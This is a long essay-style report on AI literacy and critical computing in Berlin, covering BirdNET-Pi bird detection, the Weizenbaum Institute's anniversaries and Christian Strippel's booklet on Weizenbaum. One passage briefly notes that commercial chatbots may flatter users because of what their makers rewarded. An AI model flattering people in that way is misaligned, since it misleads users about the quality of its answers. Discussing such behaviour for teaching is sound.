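The AI Ideas Workshop, an initiative of the environment ministry, has an office in Berlin-Neukölln. Klug (2025), in *KI für den Naturschutz*, lists its consultations, cloud services, themed evenings and pilot projects, such as finding seagrass in the Baltic and tracking bird migration at night. According to the Prototype Fund, Ullrich worked on science communication and teaching. The pilot projects are the team's work rather than his.

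One of its workshops uses BirdNET-Pi, a free program that identifies birds by their calls and runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, with a microphone attached. In a similar course, *Let’s Create a BirdNET-Pi!*, participants set up a device that records the birds in their garden, analyses the sounds on the spot and lists the species on a web page. The model comes already trained, so building the device mostly teaches them how the parts fit together.

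The model converts three seconds of sound at a time into a picture of which pitches were loud at which moment. A neural network then gives each species it can recognize a score between 0 and 1. The device reports a species when its score exceeds a minimum that the owner can change. Ullrich argues that somebody has to interpret this score.

A confidence score of 0.8 measures how well the sound matches what the network learned to associate with a species, not the probability that the bird was there. If the software reports a blackbird in a Berlin courtyard with that score, it is almost certainly right, because blackbirds are common there. The same score for a bird that nobody has seen in the region for fifty years is probably a mistake. The software can use the place and date to rule out unlikely species, but someone who knows the local birds still has to check the remaining identifications.

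The nature agency of the German state of Hesse (HLNUG) tested BirdNET in a pilot project. Its *Akustisches Vogelmonitoring* reports 96,068 detections of 252 species. People checked 15,033 of the detections and could confirm only 118 of the species. Typical confusions were between blackbirds and song thrushes, and between white and grey wagtails.

This sounds worse than it is, because a model can be right nearly all the time and still produce a very unreliable list of species. Common birds account for most of the detections, while each rare error can add a new name. Even if only one detection in 500 had been wrong, there would have been about 190 errors, enough to put all 134 unconfirmed species on the list by mistake. The figures don't show how many detections were wrong, and some of those species may really have been present.

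Checking a detection means listening to the recording. Even correct detections don't show how many birds there are, because one blackbird that sings all morning can produce hundreds of detections and a silent bird produces none. Whether a few confirmed calls justify stopping a building project depends on what people want to protect and what they would give up for it.

The device also gives its owner some literal control. A microphone in a garden picks up the neighbours as well as the birds, so it matters that the analysis runs on the owner's computer. Local analysis doesn't guarantee privacy, though, because users can still share their recordings. Raspberry Pi's *Classify birds acoustically with BirdNET-Pi* praises this worldwide sharing above all.

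### Informational sustainability

In a second project, from 2022 to 2023, Ullrich and his collaborators proposed the concept of informational sustainability. People usually divide sustainability into ecological, economic and social parts, and the new concept concerns the information all three depend on. It builds on informational self-determination, the principle in German data protection law that people may decide who learns what about them.

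A coastal town that wants to save its seagrass, for instance, needs measurements of the seabed, people who can read them, and somewhere to argue about what to do. The project was mainly about providing somewhere to argue. The Enlightenment depended on public reasoning, which needs publics. People used to meet in salons and coffee houses to discuss what they had all read in the leading media of the time. In its description, the Weizenbaum Institute asks whether mass media still exist, or only "hyper-individual media" that are shaped by economic pressure and psychological tricks and can make it harder to take part in society.

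In *AI Literacy for the Common Good* (2024), Ullrich and Reinhard Messerschmidt rely on Kant's idea of the public use of reason, in which people put their arguments before everyone who can read them. They admit that some criticism of the idea is justified but see no good alternative in a society whose members hold different values. Since most people have no direct access to research, they also need journals, science communicators and public institutes to pass it on.

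This makes the case for education more realistic. Nobody can learn enough to interpret every number that affects them, but in a functioning public a few people check a system and the others hear about it. The loan applicant benefits if a newspaper has examined the bank's program. The concept is still undeveloped, though. The project description doesn't explain how to tell whether a society's supply of information is sustainable.

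### Asking first whether AI is needed

Knaut and Ullrich's proposed oath requires computer scientists to ask whether people need a system before they ask how to build it. It is hard to ask this openly at the AI Ideas Workshop, whose name already implies that AI is needed. *KI-Leuchttürme Vernetzungstreffen 2024* (2024), by ZUG, the company that runs the workshop for the ministry, explains that the workshop belongs to a government programme called "Artificial Intelligence for Environment and Climate". Ullrich and Messerschmidt themselves complain that the incentive to join the "AI hype game" for funding drowns out critical voices.

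The best reply is in the same article, which states that simple models, such as decision trees, and even plain statistics often match or outperform large neural networks with considerably less effort. Anyone who proposes an AI system for environmental work should therefore show what it adds. The article doesn't apply this rule to the AI Ideas Workshop, but it would suit a consultation there. Civic Coding, the federal network to which the workshop belongs, describes it as a contact point for digital tools and data analysis as well as AI, so an adviser could presumably recommend a spreadsheet instead of an AI system. The workshop does not seem to have published a count of how often this happens, which would settle the matter better than any statement of principle.

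The pilot on night migration probably passes the test. People wanted to know which birds fly over in the dark long before a program could identify them, and nobody has time to listen to months of recordings. The case for "Citronella", a talking tree, is much weaker. 48 Stunden Neukölln's *Eco AI Lab* (2025) announced it as an artistic project by the AI Ideas Workshop that uses AI and environmental data to start a discussion about people and nature. A year earlier, Ullrich and Messerschmidt had warned against treating AI as if it were human, and had then immediately mentioned city trees that complain about their living conditions as an example of the ideas in circulation. A talking tree is a strange way to demystify AI because it invites the ELIZA effect, and a plain display of soil dryness would give visitors the same facts. It may still be worth having as art.

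### From small models to closed ones

Someone who has trained matchboxes or installed a bird detector still doesn't know what data a company used for its chatbot, or what hidden instructions the chatbot receives before each conversation. Ullrich and Messerschmidt want companies to disclose both. They expect little from publishing the system's calculations, because a list of distances between words doesn't show why the system treats two of them as similar. They also aren't satisfied with having a second AI system explain the first, since it may only produce a plausible text that most people accept. They have more hope for open models, which anyone can download and examine.

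That reply is mostly political, and it helps users only if companies or governments act on it. But the article also contains a teaching example that applies to closed systems. Ullrich and Messerschmidt imagine a language model trained on every storybook in a country's libraries. Asked to complete a sentence about what a knight wanted to do, it writes "defeat a dragon". Its developers would prefer "save the dragon", since dragons are an endangered species, so they mark the first answer as wrong, meaning only that they didn't want it, and train the model towards the second. Pupils can learn much the same lesson from the matchboxes, which end up playing whatever the operator has rewarded. A pupil who understands this can ask what the makers of any commercial chatbot rewarded, and will be less surprised when it flatters her. This use of the small models is this report's argument, not Ullrich's.

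Users can also examine a closed system without access to the company's computers. Ullrich and Messerschmidt describe asking ChatGPT for ten important philosophers and getting ten men from the Western tradition. When they asked it to include women and thinkers from other cultures, it apologised and changed the list. They suggest discussing why the first list seemed the most plausible, and why ChatGPT responded as if the request were an accusation.

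Explanations of how AI works can also mislead. Ullrich and Messerschmidt write that an image generator makes thousands of pictures until a second system recognises a raven in a tree. Most current generators instead start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the user's text. They also say that the dominant approach to AI has been at a dead end for years, which progress since then has refuted. They call modern information technology "not particularly complicated". A good teacher can indeed explain the training procedure in an hour, but what a large network has learned is complicated, and a pupil who knows only the procedure may badly underestimate the result.

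A course could correct for this with a simple exercise. Pupils write twenty questions whose answers they can check, predict which ones a chatbot will get right, and count how many of their predictions were correct. They would learn how well they judge the system, and they could repeat the exercise whenever a new model came out.

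## The Weizenbaum Institute and the critical tradition

Ullrich planned his AI workshops with the Methods Lab of the Weizenbaum Institute. According to the institute's *About Joseph Weizenbaum*, it grew out of the German government's 2014 decision to set up a "German Internet Institute" to study the ethical, legal and economic sides of the internet and how people take part in a digital society. A research consortium from Berlin and Brandenburg won with a plan for interdisciplinary basic research, and the institute opened in Berlin in 2017. The federal research ministry and the State of Berlin fund it, according to the German science news service idw (2023).

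According to the institute, its founders wanted a name that suited this programme and soon thought of Weizenbaum. The institute calls his "informed, value-based criticism" a model for its work. It also says he was instrumental in developing the internet, which seems overstated. The chronology of his life that the institute published in 2026 lists a banking system, a programming language and ELIZA, but no work on the internet.

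Ullrich gave up his research group before the institute's two Weizenbaum anniversaries, in 2023 and 2026, but remained an associate researcher. There is no evidence that he took part in either anniversary, and he is not among the speakers listed for the institute's workshop on Weizenbaum in November 2023. His known contribution to the centenary is the issue of FIfF's journal that he edited with Knaut.

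### Two anniversaries

The institute called its centenary programme W100. Christiane Floyd gave the opening talk in January 2023, and more than 400 people attended the annual conference that summer, on site or online. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Celebrating Joseph Weizenbaum's 100th Birthday* also lists a four-part audio series, in which researchers and people who knew Weizenbaum discuss his legacy, and a special issue of the institute's journal, on peace, care and the regulation of technology. Judging by their titles, the conference and the special issue were more about current problems than about Weizenbaum.

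In September 2023 the institute held a symposium in New York with two Berlin universities and New York University's German centre. Freie Universität Berlin reports that the first day covered present-day AI, including whether a few companies in Silicon Valley had already determined what regulation could achieve. The second day covered Weizenbaum's life, including his emigration.

In his abstract in the Weizenbaum Institute's programme for the November workshop, Zachary Loeb points out that the American writer Lewis Mumford described computers as an authoritarian technology before the ELIZA paper appeared, and that Weizenbaum openly acknowledged his debt to Mumford. This supports Sarasin's objection that Weizenbaum was not a lone dissenter. The institute deserves credit for including research that makes its namesake look less exceptional.

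The centenary also included "ELIZA reloaded", a project on how generative AI changes knowledge work in programming, science and consulting. These fields suit such a study because people in them constantly mix routine with judgment, and researchers could observe which of the two they hand over to AI. The institute's centenary page describes the project but gives no findings. Any observations from 2023 would describe an early stage, since programmers then used AI mostly for short pieces of code and now give it whole tasks.

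The guiding question of the 2026 anniversary, "60 years of ELIZA, 50 years of computer criticism", is where the boundary lies between what people can calculate and what they can answer for. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Power, Corruption, and Lies* announces a lecture in the programme by the American historian W. Patrick McCray, with the subtitle "Joe Weizenbaum and the Myth of 'Thinking Machines'". McCray also gave a lecture with this title in Basel in November. In the abstract, printed in eikones' *Media Studies and AI Literacies* (2026), he calls *Computer Power and Human Reason* a high-water mark of early AI criticism and adds that it appeared when many people were already pessimistic about the power of large technological systems.

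The institute announced a September talk on *Inventing ELIZA*, a book in which eight researchers analyse the program's code and history. The media theorist Sarah Sharma followed in November. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Insufferable Tools* (2026), she argues in her book that technology giants have turned their users into tools.

In October the institute's journal published an essay by Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University, a critic of AI since the 1980s. In *Why Computers Still Can't Chat*, Suchman (2026) argues that people who talk to each other work out together what they mean, within an open-ended world that they share. She holds that nobody can translate this ability into the digital input that computers need. In the ordinary sense of the word, though, computers plainly can chat. Current systems respond with clarifying questions and revise their answers when users correct them,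 which is a large part of working out a meaning together. Suchman also wants to draw attention to the people and economic interests responsible for what such systems do, and that part of her argument doesn't depend on whether computers can chat.

### Strippel's booklet

The institute's most accessible account of Weizenbaum is a booklet of about eighty pages by Christian Strippel, one of its researchers. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *New Publication* (2026), it is the English edition of a German title in a series that the institute publishes with Berlin's state agency for political education. In the Weizenbaum Institute's *Myths and Criticism of Artificial Intelligence*, Strippel introduces ELIZA and then explains Weizenbaum's views that people should not give computers some tasks, on moral grounds, and that no technology can fix social problems. For example, a child who learns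 badly may have an overworked teacher, trouble at home or bullies in the class, and a computer would only hide these causes.

Strippel's best example is parcel delivery. Companies have talked for years about robots and drones that would deliver parcels faster. Delivery times have fallen, he writes, but largely because the prospect of robots has pressed workers to speed up and try to work like machines to avoid being replaced by them. He offers no evidence, and ordinary competition between delivery firms could explain much of the speedup. But the example fills a gap in Weizenbaum's claim that computers change people's image of themselves, because it suggests how this could happen, even if the robots never arrive.

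The chapter on military use starts from Weizenbaum's rule that scientists must assume the military will use any technology that civilians use. He had reason to think so, having programmed in the 1950s at a US Navy missile base and for a company that developed ground-to-air missiles. The Pentagon later paid for most of the MIT project he joined in 1963. Strippel applies the rule to self-steering attack drones in Ukraine and to the systems the Israeli military used to select buildings and people as targets in Gaza. He fears that cheaper and more "efficient" operations could make governments readier to use force. Weizenbaum's rule is too sweeping as a forecast, but researchers who follow it can't claim to be surprised when the military uses their work. Strippel's concern applies even if the systems work well, since a more accurate system could make an attack more tempting.

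In the English text, Strippel writes that the European Union has not excluded military systems from its Artificial Intelligence Act. This is wrong, because the Act expressly exempts systems used only for military purposes. The mistake weakens his case, since the exemption is a better reason for concern than his claim.

The chapter on ecological harm draws least on Weizenbaum, taking from him the conviction that technology alone cannot stop climate change and a call for "resistance to greed". The rest mainly describes mining. In the Atacama Desert, companies pump up salty groundwater and let it evaporate to obtain lithium for batteries, while the region's drinking water becomes scarcer and saltier. In eastern Congo, armed groups finance a war with coltan, an ore used in electronics. Strippel admits that this harm comes from computers in general. By his own figures, a smartphone contains about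 a gram of lithium and an electric car several kilograms, so lithium is a poor measure of the damage AI does. He mentions AI's use of electricity and cooling water but gives no quantities, so readers cannot weigh the damage against a benefit such as better monitoring of seagrass.

Strippel has better material on social risks. Asked in 1985 whether computers would change society, Weizenbaum called them "a fundamentally conservative force". He argued that without computers, banks would have had to decentralise as the population grew. He had helped prevent this himself as one of the programmers of Bank of America's cheque-processing system. Strippel applies this idea to generative AI, which learns stereotypes from the internet and repeats them. Developers try to correct this with hidden instructions and cleaner data. Workers in countries such as Kenya and India do much of the cleaning, some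 for about two dollars an hour.

Strippel then asks whether society should endanger its democracy just to have texts and images at the touch of a button. He supposes that Weizenbaum would probably have said no and advised against developing the technology further. He may be right about Weizenbaum, but the word "just" makes the question loaded. The same kind of model is useful for many other things, and people who want to stop its development have to count those benefits too.

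Other parts of the booklet are also out of date. Strippel still writes in 2026 that all existing AI is limited to specific tasks. He also lists predictions by AI's pioneers and says none has come true. In one of them, from 1955, McCarthy and his colleagues hoped to find out soon how machines could solve problems then reserved for humans. Their timetable was absurd, but machines now solve such problems. Readers who learn from the booklet that these forecasts always fail will be badly prepared when one comes true.

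### Two sets of questions

The booklet ends with three groups of questions for people who hear or read about AI. How does the talk about AI portray human beings? If someone presents AI as the solution to a problem, what kind of problem is it? Who benefits from AI's potential, and who cannot?

Strippel's question about the kind of problem serves a similar purpose to Knaut and Ullrich's "Do we really need this?", but the two can lead to different answers. Strippel takes the example of software that deletes hate speech, which he classes as a social problem. He concludes that deletion probably doesn't solve it, because the reasons for the hatred remain and the people who write it will find other outlets. Someone who asks whether people need the software might well say yes, because a woman who receives two hundred threats a day is better off not seeing them, even if the senders' views don't change.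 Strippel's question helps expose exaggerated promises, but it can also make a partial remedy seem fraudulent.

Strippel's question about who benefits improves on Knaut and Ullrich's "Is it good?", which invites a single answer for everybody. In a 1979 passage that Capurro quotes in FIfF-Kommunikation, Weizenbaum similarly asked who gained from technological progress and who its victims were. He then asked what limits people, and scientists and engineers in particular, ought to impose on the use of computers. Strippel explains Weizenbaum's limits in an earlier chapter, but his closing list has questions about how to tackle problems and what to do about injustice, and none about limits.

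The difference comes partly from the audience. In their commentary on Weizenbaum's 1972 essay, Knaut and Ullrich address people who build or commission software and can refuse to. Strippel writes for citizens, who usually encounter a system after someone has decided to build it. But citizens also vote and sit on school boards and works councils, where they could reject a system, so a question about refusal would have been useful to them.

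### The older carriers

An award carried Weizenbaum's name long before the institute did. An international society for information ethics has given the Joseph Weizenbaum Award every two years since 2009. FIfF, the association he co-founded, has named all its prizes after him. Its study prize goes to outstanding theses on informatics and society. According to FIfF-Kommunikation's *#FIfFKon22* (2023), Marte Henningsen was one of the 2022 winners, for a thesis on how explainable AI could reduce bias in programs that classify texts. FIfF also awards a medal for a life's work in the field, which Floyd received for 2021.

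In 2022 FIfF added a prize for peace and social responsibility and gave it to Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, who was then in a British prison fighting extradition to the United States. The association called him a political prisoner. Reasonable people disagree about Assange, but the award sided against an allied government in an ongoing case. An institute that depends on a federal ministry would be very unlikely to do the same. FIfF can because volunteers produce its journal, and members' fees and donations cover its costs.

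Coy's group at Humboldt University passed the tradition on through teaching and personal contact. Ullrich, Knaut and Constanze Kurz, now a spokeswoman for the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, all worked there and write that they could research and teach in Weizenbaum's spirit. Kurz writes in FIfF-Kommunikation that she heard Weizenbaum claim that any page of any new book in a university library would contain a mistake. He told her to try it, but warned her that it could become a neurosis. She has opened every new academic book at a random page ever since. Strippel's page on the AI Act does contain a mistake.

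### "Not always aware of his influence"

In their editorial for the centenary issue, Knaut and Ullrich write that researchers from every discipline gather under Weizenbaum's name at the Berlin institute, "not always aware of his influence". The remark may be a dig, but it comes in a passage about how far his influence reaches beyond computer science, so it could also mean that he shapes the work of people who have never read him. Ullrich was in a position to know, having led a group at the institute until three months earlier, but he and Knaut give no examples.

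The remark appeared in December 2022, just before W100, and the institute has since done a great deal to make Weizenbaum known. But much of the historical work seems to rest on a few people. Strippel wrote the booklet with help from Magnus Rust of the University of Basel, and the two opened the 2023 workshop. They are also editing the journal's special issue on ELIZA, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Special Issue "Celebrating 60 Years of ELIZA?"* (2025). So Knaut and Ullrich may still be right about the average researcher there. Counting how often the institute's publications cite Weizenbaum would help settle the question, though it would miss people who share his concerns without citing him. The institute has research groups called "Technology, Power, and Domination" and "Working with Artificial Intelligence", both subjects he would have recognised.

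Weizenbaum called himself a heretic and a dissident, but he was also a tenured professor at MIT and received a high German state honour in 2001. These ties to institutions did not silence him, and state funding has not kept the institute from criticising the state. Writing about border control, Strippel names Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees among the authorities that invest heavily in AI, and says that such uses would often be illegal in the civilian sector.

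The institute is well suited to patient work that a dissident rarely has time for, such as paying historians, opening archives to the public and giving away a booklet in two languages, but it cannot take Weizenbaum's risks for him. Capurro calls him a *parrhesiastes*, the ancient Greek term for someone who speaks a truth that may be dangerous to the speaker. Weizenbaum's targets included colleagues in his own department, whereas a Berlin researcher who attacks Silicon Valley does not offend anyone who decides on her contract. The nearest equivalent to his criticism would be to question the growth of publicly funded research on digitalisation, as Knaut and Ullrich did when they mocked their field for researching funding.

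The institute's mission fits awkwardly with another part of the legacy. The institute promises the "critical exploration and constructive shaping of digitalization", and people who shape something have usually accepted that it will happen. This wording still allows a researcher to recommend that a ministry drop a project, and a public institute could do so with more authority than an association of volunteers. Strippel comes close to such a recommendation when he discusses the migration office, but he describes the harm without saying that the office should give up the systems.
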